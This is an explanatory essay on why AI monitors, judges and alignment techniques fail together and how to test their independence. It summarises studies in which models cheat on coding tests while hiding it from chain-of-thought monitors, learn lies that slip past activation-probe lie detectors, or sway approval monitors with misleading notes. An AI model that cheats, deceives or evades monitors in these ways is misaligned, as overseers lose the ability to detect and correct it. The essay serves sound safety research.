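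Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because models with nothing else in common can choose the same plausible wrong option. This is the problem of uneven difficulty again, and the agreement is just as misleading to someone who accepts an answer because two models gave it.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, started from an older score that corrects for accuracy:

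(observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would match on 82%. If they actually match on 91%, that is 9 points above 82% out of a possible 18, so the score is 0.5. Independent models score zero, and models that always succeed and fail together score one. Goel and colleagues refined the score to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option.

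They applied it to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main reason for this trend.

Models that judge other models' answers also favoured models that make mistakes similar to their own. One large Qwen model, working without an answer key, marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. The bias extended to similar models from other companies, and it remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

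### What is a panel of models worth?

Some developers try to avoid one judge's bias by having several models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models classified whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human readers chose.

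The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The formula for the effective number of thermometers gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was wrong about 9% of the time. People disagreed about many of these items, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings. However, the effective number of judges was also about two when the models had to choose the better of two answers.

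A majority vote can even do worse than the best model in it. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. But models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option, so that option often won the vote.

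The average correlation between pairs doesn't show how often a whole panel will fail. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of bad case and three monitors, X, Y and Z:

| Kind of bad case | First panel: who misses it | Second panel: who misses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | X, Y and Z | Nobody |
| B | X | X and Y |
| C | Y | X and Z |
| D | Z | Y and Z |

In both panels, each monitor misses half of the cases and each pair misses a quarter together, as independent monitors would. But all the monitors in the first panel miss the same quarter of cases, while in the second panel at least one monitor catches each case.

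*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this point in general and measures the effect. All 67 models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models was 2.1%. Because 17 problems is a small sample, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. No vote among those models, or any other method of choosing between their answers, can have an error rate below the true rate.

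### Does it help to mix model families?

For two monitors with miss rates p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their misses, the joint miss rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of bad cases and the correlation between their misses (ρ) is 0.36, both miss 4.2% of those cases. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces that to 3.3%. Halving each monitor's miss rate while keeping ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2.0%.

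Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to explain why mixing model families helped so little in their own tests. They had 15 models from five families judge whether factual claims were true, and trained activation probes on the models in two ways:

| Type of probe | Correlation, same family | Correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
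|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, based on average activations | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic, fitted to separate true from false | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With either type of probe, errors were less correlated when the two models came from different families, but cross-family pairs of logistic probes jointly accepted slightly more false claims. Reading activations instead of written answers helped more. Pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for pairs of written answers. This was only because the probes were more accurate, and their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers. These comparisons don't show how well a probe would work with a monitor that reads text, which is the combination OpenAI uses.

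Two agents' failures are more closely linked when both agents use the same model. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents were copies of one model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one of them failed. Replacing the second copy with a different model weakened the link significantly. Choosing that model from another company made no significant further difference.

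Koran and colleagues (2026) report the most encouraging result on diverse monitors in *Ensemble monitoring for AI control*. They built twelve monitors from a single model, GPT-4.1-mini, by varying its instructions and training. About 95% of their diverse groups of five beat one call to the larger GPT-4.1 at roughly the same cost, as Jha (2026) recounts in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*. The best diverse group of three gained 2.4 times as much as three identical monitors. Koran and colleagues had not tested whether monitors from different model families would do better.

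Jha tested 24 monitors from nine families on the same collection of programs, some of which contained deliberate flaws. Each monitor's skill score was its average detection rate across settings with at most 10% false alarms, so guessing scores 0.05 and a perfect monitor scores 1. More skilled monitors agreed more with the rest of the pool (rank correlation 0.84). Replacing one monitor in a pair with an equally skilled one from another family brought no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 0.01.

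Low correlation between monitors can be a bad sign. Two monitors that each flag 10% of programs at random have independent errors, but together they miss 81% of the bad programs. Two good monitors that each miss 10% of the bad programs, with a correlation of 0.5, jointly miss only 5.5%. Good monitors tend to give the same programs high scores because both detect the flaws, whereas poor ones disagree because their scores are mostly noise. When Jha chose groups of three monitors purely for low correlation, they scored 0.07 on new data, hardly better than guessing. Groups chosen for skill scored 0.72, and the best single monitor scored 0.73.

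This doesn't contradict Koran and colleagues, who had themselves noticed that choosing monitors only for disagreement did worse than choosing at random. They compared groups with one ordinary monitor, while Jha compared each group with its own best member, which is harder to beat. Jha's best group of differently instructed copies of one model also gained 52% when measured against an ordinary monitor. Developers may do well to combine their monitors if all of them are mediocre, but should probably start with a much better one if they can identify it.

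### Giving monitors different evidence

All these panels read the same material. In the three-way match that accountants use, each document comes from someone with separate information. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested whether AI monitors also benefit from having separate information.

Zanolini tested AI monitors that decide whether an AI agent's proposed payment to a supplier goes ahead. Each monitor saw the proposal, a note from the agent and one of three records: the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier or the supplier's website. Any one of these records was enough to check the account number and amount. Zanolini paired each of four small models from different companies with each record, making twelve monitors. Some tests included false or misleading material meant to get a fraudulent payment approved or a correct one blocked.

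A pilot that treated wrong approvals and wrong refusals alike led to the conclusion that no rule for combining the verdicts could prevent both. When Zanolini separated the two, wrong approvals depended on the records, while wrong refusals were spread across records and model families. Zanolini wrote down predictions based on this pattern and tested them on 6,560 new items.

The pattern for approvals held. On 99.9% of the 3,120 fraudulent items, any wrong approvals all came from monitors reading the same record. Two monitors with the same record tended to approve the same frauds (rank correlation 0.77), but two from the same model family did not. The design made part of this inevitable, since a false invoice can't mislead a monitor that never reads it. But the experiment could still have shown that some families weren't misled by a false record, or that the agent's note alone was enough to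 get a fraud approved, and neither happened much.

Wrong refusals had a different shared cause, the agent's note, which all twelve monitors read. In the worst cases, eight to ten of them refused a correct payment. The note swayed some models much more than others. When Zanolini hid it from the monitors, wrong refusals fell almost to their normal level.

This difference led to the rule of paying only if the approving monitors have read at least two different records. Counting records can work better than counting votes. Suppose four monitors read the same false invoice. It could mislead all four, so a safe vote count would have to require at least five approvals.

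| Situation | Monitors that approve | Five votes needed | Two records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud backed by a false invoice | Four invoice readers | Blocked | Blocked |
| Correct payment that nine monitors wrongly refuse | Two invoice readers and one website reader | Blocked | Paid |

In the main test, the two-record rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best vote count, which gave more weight to monitors that had been accurate in training, blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. A simple majority blocked 57% of correct payments. The blocking rates include deliberate attempts to block correct payments, so they would be lower in ordinary business. The two-record rule's advantage shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 percentage points when Zanolini tested the rules on material aimed at a model family that had not been used to set the rules.

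#### The worst case and the rule engine

Zanolini had also predicted that wrong refusals would never leave all the remaining approvals dependent on a single record, but this prediction failed. In one set of tests, ten of the twelve monitors typically refused correct payments, and the two that approved them both read the invoice. A fraud with a false invoice could produce the same twelve verdicts. No rule based only on those verdicts can distinguish the two cases, so it must either block the correct payment or allow the fraud. Zanolini reported this as a negative result for the twelve monitors, as promised before the tests.

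Adding a rule engine solved the problem in the cases tested. This ordinary program compares the account number and amount with the company's record of the supplier. It doesn't interpret text, so a note can't change its decision, though a false record still can. In the case that had failed, the rule engine and the two invoice readers all approved the payment, so the approvals now covered two records. With all thirteen monitors, the two-record rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best vote count.

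The rule engine contributes less to a vote, because a majority of misled models can outvote it. It also can't check a message or a contract clause, because neither has fields to compare. Zanolini concedes that if all three records were structured data, three rule engines could do this job without language models.

#### Do stronger models need the rule?

Zanolini also tried larger models, without fixing the predictions in advance. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from three competing companies, but they gave the same verdict in all 1,020 comparisons. Each was wrong exactly when its own record was false. Giving all three the same invoice would therefore have been no better than giving it to one. Gemini 4 Argon differed from them only once, when it refused a correct payment.

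Misleading notes almost never swayed these models, so with one monitor on each record, a simple two-out-of-three vote worked as well as counting records. But most of the misleading material had been written for the small models, and DeepSeek-V3.2, also a large model, was about as easy to sway as some of the small ones.

Opus refused 30% of correct payments when the record appeared to show signs of tampering, while Astra, Argon and DeepSeek refused none. Suppose two of the three records look suspicious, the monitors reading them each independently refuse 30% of correct payments, and a rule engine reading the third approves them all. Requiring all three approvals would let through only 49% of correct payments, while requiring any two would let through 91%.

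The payments were invented, and the three records were independent because Zanolini designed them that way. In a real company, the website and the internal record might both draw on the same database, in which case they would count as one record. The rule also doesn't cover a payment that matches every record but should never have been requested.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers also rely on several methods to make a model behave well in the first place, and those methods can share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare seven techniques for aligning AI, which means making its behaviour match what people intend:

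- Human feedback: people rate the model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns in a model's activations that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
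- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined result.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked which of seven conditions would create a non-negligible chance of failure. They used published research and their own reasoning to rate each combination as a weakness, not a weakness or unclear.

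| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the extra cost or lower performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | – |
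| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave widely | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | – |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | – |

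Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are easy to add to current methods, but they share five of the seven weaknesses. A developer who used all three would therefore have less protection than three techniques with different weaknesses would give. Debate and representation engineering clearly share only one weakness, the last in the table, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them.

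The table is a set of judgements, and some are debatable. Dung and Mai warn in the accompanying text that iterated amplification may be open to deception and collusion, but the table marks it as vulnerable to neither. The table also doesn't measure how correlated the techniques' failures are. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to sudden jumps in capability but fail at different levels, and the table doesn't estimate how likely any condition is. It leaves out monitoring, which Dung and Mai treat as a different kind of safeguard that could usefully add to these seven.

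### An adversary who looks for the gaps

When the magazine Foom reported on this work, one reader objected that correlations don't matter against an intelligent adversary, because the adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen together. For example, a burglar can cut the power and pick the lock on the same night.

OscarD (2025) argues in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* that an adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each, so a sufficiently capable one may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. For example, installing more consumer antivirus programs won't stop government hackers who know of unpatched flaws. One very strong layer might be a better use of the same money. But OscarD accepts that layers whose failures are less correlated can still be valuable, even if each has only a small chance of stopping an attack.

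One reply is that the adversary may not know which defences exist, and may set off an alarm by trying to find out. Suppose a company has five hidden checks, each with an independent 20% chance of catching an attempt that wasn't designed to evade it. Such an attempt gets past all five only 33% of the time. If the company shuts the adversary down after catching it once, the adversary can't use what it has learned.

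The reply is weaker if the adversary can keep trying, as the supplier did by testing one paint recipe after another. Companies also publish descriptions of their safeguards, which may be in a model's training data. And secrecy doesn't protect against a weakness that all the checks share.

A defence is safer if it still works when the adversary knows about it. To test this, Zanolini searched 84 kinds of misleading material for the kind that did the most damage to each rule, then tried it on new payments. No rule approved a fraud. In the worst case for each, the two-record rule blocked 10% of correct payments, the weighted vote 60% and the simple majority all of them. Untested material might do more damage. But an adversary who knows the two-record rule still has to falsify two independent records to get a fraud approved, and knowing the rule doesn't make that any easier.

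## Does a monitor still measure anything after a model is trained against it?

An adversary trying to get past a set of monitors has to find their weak points by trial and error. When a developer trains a model against a monitor, training does a similar search, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a scorer gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the best-rewarded ones more likely. If the developer reduces the reward whenever a monitor flags an attempt, the model can earn more by misbehaving less, or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't catch. The second change can increase the reward more, because an undetected cheat still earns the reward for finishing the task.

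### Selecting with a test and training against it

A monitor that only checks finished models puts no such pressure on them. In March 2025 the researcher Matt MacDermott illustrated the difference with a calculation. In his example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, but only 10% of them work. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

If the developer trains 100 models without using the test, ten are aligned and nine of those pass. Of the 90 misaligned models, nine also pass. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

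The developer could instead penalise models during training for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass without becoming aligned, and training will usually produce that change. Nearly every model then passes, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at about 10%.

The same arithmetic shows what a second test of equal accuracy would add:

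| How the developer uses the tests | Aligned models that pass, out of 10 | Misaligned models that pass, out of 90 | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects with one test | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Trains against one test | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Selects with two independent tests | 8.1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Selects with two fully correlated tests | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Trains against one test, selects with an independent one | 9 | 9 | 50% |

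The errors of most real pairs of tests are partly correlated. If the correlation is 0.36, as it was for some pairs of activation probes from the same model family, selecting with both tests gives 69%.

These results follow from Bayes' rule:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

Selecting models with one test raises the odds that a passing model is aligned from 1:9 to 1:1. Training against the test instead pushes the ratio of aligned models' pass rate to misaligned models' pass rate towards one, at which point a pass is no evidence of alignment. But the training may also make more models aligned. If it made half of them aligned instead of a tenth, a model would have a 50% chance of being aligned, the same as under selection, and passing an independent held-back test could raise that to 90%. So MacDermott's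 pessimistic figure depends on the assumption that getting around the test is much easier than becoming aligned.

Selection requires many training runs. Only 18 models in 100 pass one test, so a developer needs between five and six full training runs, on average, to get a model that passes, and about 11 if there are two independent tests. A company that can afford only one large run has a strong reason to train against its tests instead of selecting.

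The ideas may also succeed or fail together. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of the ideas work, or that it is hard and none of them do. On average, 10% of the ideas still work. But a developer who keeps trying until some model passes will get an aligned one only about 35% of the time, because in the hard case every model that passes is misaligned. A long run of failures would be evidence that this is the hard case.

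### Penalising suspicious reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat by making the tests pass without writing a working program. A monitor read the model's chain of thought, and training penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat.

A little training against the monitor reduced cheating. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recounts that with more of it, the model kept cheating but no longer made this obvious in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues could tell it was still cheating because they had a separate record of which programs worked, which they used only for evaluation. A developer who had only the monitor would have seen fewer flags and concluded that the penalty had worked.

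OpenAI and Anthropic have both since let graders see chains of thought by mistake. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's case in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic's mistake exposed the reasoning in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three Claude models.

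OpenAI found that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grades, and that its score for how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood's reviewer thought serious damage was unlikely and said this evidence removed about 80% of the concern.

The remaining concern is about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those. That would be about one attempt in 67,000, but large training runs include so many attempts that this might still teach the model to stop mentioning such a wish. OpenAI's score would stay the same if nothing else in the reasoning changed.

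### Averaging several reward models

A developer could try to avoid the problem by training against several scorers at once. In 2023 two groups tried this with reward models, which learn from people's choices between answers to predict which one they will prefer.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several reward models from different random starting points and combined their scores by taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty when the models disagreed. When they used the combined score to pick the best of many answers, the last two methods almost eliminated overoptimization, where higher scores go with worse answers. In reinforcement learning, those two methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model prevented it in their tests.

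Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*. They found that ensembles of reward models reduced gaming but did not end it. The ensembles worked better when each reward model had its own pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, than when the models differed only in later training. Even then, all the reward models sometimes gave high scores to the same bad answers, because they had learned similar mistakes.

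Averaging does not remove such shared errors, which were large in Kohli's panel of nine language models. Other researchers have tried scorers that use the model's activations as evidence instead.

### When a lie detector makes a model honest

Training against a detector can produce honesty under some conditions. Cundy and Gleave (2025) looked for those conditions in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 invented conversations. In one, a finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, and the company's log shows that its app recommended unsuitable content to children. One prewritten reply admits this and another denies it.

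An activation probe, trained on 5% of the data, served as the lie detector. The simulated reviewers liked lies unless the probe caught them, so an undetected lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a detected lie −1. If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average lie is worth

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

This is less than a truthful answer scores once t exceeds one third. A model that can't predict which lies the probe will catch should therefore become honest even if the probe is poor. But a model that learns to tell only the lies the probe misses scores 2 points for each, so lying scores more than honesty unless the probe catches every lie.

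Cundy and Gleave trained a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) in two ways. In the first, the model wrote its own replies and learned from their scores, which let it explore. In the second, it learned only from the ready-written pairs. Three of the trained models show the pattern:

| How the model learned | Lies in the training data that the detector caught | Lies in the model's replies after training |
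|---|---|---|
| From scores on its own replies | 95% | 8% |
| From scores on its own replies | 57% | 93% |
| From ready-written pairs | 82% | 15% |

When the model could explore, lying rose sharply once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. A more accurate reward model generally made the model lie more, presumably because it represented the detector's blind spots more accurately.

Training can also include a penalty for moving away from an honest starting model. When the detector caught around 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak one about 90% of replies were undetected lies. With a detector that caught around 91%, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

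The detector could still partly distinguish lies from honest replies in the model that lied 93% of the time. Most of the model's lies scored just low enough to avoid being flagged, but many still scored much higher than honest replies. A stricter threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. However, Cundy and Gleave ran the detector on the original model's activations, so the trained model could affect the score only through the text of its replies. A probe on the trained model's own activations might do worse.

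FAR.AI, the research group behind this study, later repeated it with much larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) set the detector to catch 99% of the lies in the data. After training, 34% of the replies from a model with one billion parameters were undetected lies, compared with 14% for a model with 405 billion. The trend is encouraging, but 14% is still high, because if the larger model had lied in every reply in the same way as the lies in the data, the detector would have missed only about 1% of them.

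False alarms became a serious problem when the detector was trained on other datasets. When set to catch 90% of lies, a detector trained on the same conversations flagged 0.3% of a large Llama model's honest replies, while detectors trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7% and 14%. For a Qwen model, the rate rose from 1.9% to between 43% and 67%. An expert reviews every flagged reply in this scheme, so 100,000 honest replies could lead to anywhere from 300 to 67,000 needless reviews, depending on the model and the detector's training data.

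Both studies used lies that contradicted information in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text could have found them easily. Their rewards were also artificial. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) used coding tasks on which models start to cheat without any reward designed to favour deception. Some models trained against a deception probe still learned to evade it, by changing either their activations or what they wrote. According to FAR.AI's summary, combining the detector penalty with a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model can suppress both kinds of evasion.

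Cundy and Gleave advise developers who train with lie detectors to use detectors that catch over 90% of lies, prefer training methods with less exploration, and keep the model close to a trusted honest one. They also recommend using another monitor that plays no part in training, so that developers can find out whether the model has become honest or evasive.

### Channels can degrade when nobody trains against them

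A monitor kept out of training can also lose accuracy, because training changes the model it reads. Taufeeque and colleagues measured this in four models after reinforcement learning that never used a probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, quotes their finding that the probe's average AUROC fell to 37.6% on unfamiliar material. Guessing would give 50%, so the probe tended to rank lies as more honest than truths. The standard deviation was 26 points, so the probe probably did much better on some models than on others.

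Jayabahu shows that a score below 50% doesn't prove that the models had hidden the truth from the probe or stopped representing it. In a simple game, a model learned a secret bit (a 0 or a 1) and had to report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true answer was always the answer the game called for, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have learned to detect either one.

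With rivals, the expected answer was the opposite of the true one, so a probe that had learned the expected answer would be wrong about the truth almost every time. This happened in a Gemma model that lied to every rival. The probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.6% with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 100%, which shows that the truth could still be detected.

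The game stated the secret bit in the prompt, which may make it easier to recover than a belief that the model has to work out. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies. Jayabahu did not rerun the tests in which Taufeeque and colleagues found the drop, so its cause is still unknown. A developer whose probe fails like this should try training a new one on labelled examples of both honesty and deception. Until the developer replaces the old probe, it will keep giving wrong results, whatever the cause of the failure.

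#### Less informative reasoning

Chains of thought can also become less useful without direct pressure. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) tracks two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains.

The first ability, reasoning without a chain of thought, improves as a model gets better at predicting text in pretraining. Researchers measure prediction by perplexity, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Some changes to the model's architecture also improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase the second.

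OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can use a model's reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may still write them out, and a model that can control its reasoning may not use that control to deceive. Even so, OpenAI expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent, and Astra's reduced monitorability is consistent with that.

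Others have reported similar trends. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that lower perplexity correlates strongly with being able to do more without written reasoning. When the UK's AI Security Institute tests new models, it tracks several properties that monitoring depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues there report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of these are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

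Ordinary training sometimes makes a model's reasoning more informative rather than less, as it can in the early stages of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested this across several model families and found that the improvement depended strongly on the training data, including its diversity. A developer therefore can't assume that a channel is still accurate just because nobody trained against it.

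### Training reasoning to be informative

Developers may be able to restore some of the monitorability that a model loses in training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) added a training stage that rewards a chain of thought for containing information about the answer that follows. The reward comes from the model's own probabilities, so it needs neither a monitor nor examples labelled as good or bad.

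The model writes several chains of thought and answers for one prompt. Leaving aside an adjustment for the answer's length, the reward for each chain of thought is

log(probability of its answer after this chain of thought ÷ average probability of that answer after all of them)

Suppose an answer has a probability of 80% after its own chain of thought and 20% after each of three others. The average is 35%, so the reward is log(80/35), or about 0.83. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the chain of thought would give no information about it and the reward would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative chains of thought because a monitor is most likely to misread those.

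A model could also earn this reward by giving ordinary words a private meaning. The researchers discourage this by penalising the model when a given chain of thought leads to different answers than it did before.

They tried the method on a small model that they had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks while evading a monitor of its reasoning. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked. The monitor itself stayed the same throughout:

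| Version of the model | Cheats the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| After training to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the new stage | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| After the new stage without the penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |

When the model was rewarded for longer reasoning instead, the share of cheats caught rose to only 3.9%, so the extra length explains little of the gain. After the new stage, the monitor still missed more than 60% of cheats.

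The method also helped a larger model that had been trained to keep its reasoning short. On a set of science questions, that training had lowered another model's rating of the larger model's reasoning from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The method recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length, but on a set of mathematics problems it recovered only 24% of the loss. In a summary of the work, Bakker and Anwar (2026) report that the method also helped monitors and activation probes predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning nobody had deliberately degraded.

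These gains are more convincing because the training did not target any of the monitors or probes that measured them. But the reward is now a training target, so a high score on it would not show that a model's reasoning is complete. Anwar and colleagues accept that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to conceal its reasoning selectively. The method may work by making a model reveal its misconduct or by making it behave differently, and it isn't possible to tell which from the score alone.

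### Which channels should developers hold back?

People who study AI safety disagree about which of these measurements developers should use in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* collects the main positions. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in 2025 that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model reached it or on the tools used to find that out.

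Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replies that all training rewards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow this for outputs but forbid it for activations, and thinks experiments should settle what is safe. Some goals may also be easier to specify with activations. For example, a model's internal states might show whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching, which its output doesn't show.

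John Wentworth agrees that outputs are not a special case but draws the opposite conclusion, objecting to training on outputs too. He argues that it also rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and that the problems that remain are harder to notice. His position is consistent, but it would rule out the main methods that companies now use to make models helpful and honest.

The lie-detector experiments support Nanda's view that the effect of training against a monitor depends on the circumstances. They also show why allowing such training in every case would be risky, since the same method produced a lie rate of 8% with one detector and 93% with a weaker one. Cundy and Gleave could tell these results apart only because they judged the replies separately from the detector. Anyone who trains on any channel needs another that is kept out of training.

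*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favours using some measurements in training and keeping others for evaluation. It tentatively suggests that training may be safe when the measurements are strong and diverse enough. A developer who does this has to consider what the training and evaluation measurements have in common. Two probes trained on different examples still read the same activations, so training against one could easily make the other less accurate. A hidden test of whether a program works has less in common with either probe.

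Keeping a channel out of the reward calculation doesn't shield it completely. Redwood Research notes that training on a model's outputs can also change its chain of thought, and that new models may inherit uninformative reasoning when they learn from the outputs of older ones. Redwood thinks these effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Developers who adjust the training recipe after every failure are also searching for a way to pass the held-back test, as the paint supplier did, though far more slowly than a training process that uses the test on every attempt.

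### Measuring how far the damage spreads

A developer can test how much protection a held-back channel offers by training a spare copy of a model against a different channel and counting how many more bad cases the held-back channel then misses. The tasks need a reliable record of what the model did, such as results from hidden tests. A second copy should get the same amount of training without that monitoring, because ordinary training can also degrade channels.

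The results might look like these invented figures, with every channel set to the same false-alarm rate:

| Channel | Cheats missed before training | After ordinary training | After training against the reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor | 10% | 15% | 80% |
| Review of actions | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Activation probe | 15% | 25% | 55% |

Ordinary training accounts for some of the probe's decline. Training against the reasoning monitor adds another 30 percentage points to the probe's miss rate, and only five to the miss rate of the action review. In this example the probe would be a poor backup for the reasoning monitor, even though it was the better of the two backups before training.

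Each copy has to produce new cheats for the comparison, since recordings from before the training can't show how the model's behaviour has changed. The developer also needs to try several amounts of training, because Baker and colleagues saw less cheating after a little training against the monitor and concealed cheating after more. A short experiment could therefore give false reassurance about a long training run.

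The developer should test both the original probe and a newly trained one. The original probe's score shows whether the monitor in use still works. A new probe trained on labelled examples of honesty and deception can show whether the activations still contain the information the monitor needs. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, a probe trained on one set of instructions scored 98.6% on another set, while a new probe trained on that second set scored 8%, although both had been perfect on the honest examples used to check them.

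## How can independence be tested, and what should a disagreement trigger?

Retraining a spare copy of a model shows how training pressure on one monitor affects the others. Most causes of shared failure have nothing to do with training, so finding them requires other tests. The easiest is to list what the channels have in common. Planting faults and auditing real cases take more work, but they show whether the channels actually fail together.

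### Listing what the channels share

An engineer who has traced each channel can put the results in a table, with a row for each thing that the channels might share. For an invented fuel tank, it might look like this:

| | Float gauge | High-level switch | Flow balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Liquid surface | Liquid surface | Flow in the pipes |
| Power | Supply 1 | Supply 2 | Supply 1 |
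| Maintenance | Outside contractor | Outside contractor | Plant staff |
| Where the result goes | Control-room screen | Inlet valve | Control-room screen |

The gauge and the switch depend on the same contractor, as they did at Buncefield. The gauge and the flow balance both stop working if supply 1 fails or the screen freezes. The switch and the flow balance have no shared dependency in the table, so they look like the safest pair, provided the table is complete.

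For an AI agent that writes programs, it may be easier to list the pairs directly:

| Pair of channels | What both depend on |
|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor and activation probe | The agent's own network, one logging server, and a model that judges the reasoning and also labelled the probe's training data |
| Reasoning monitor and hidden tests | The engineer who described the task |
| Activation probe and hidden tests | Nothing found so far |

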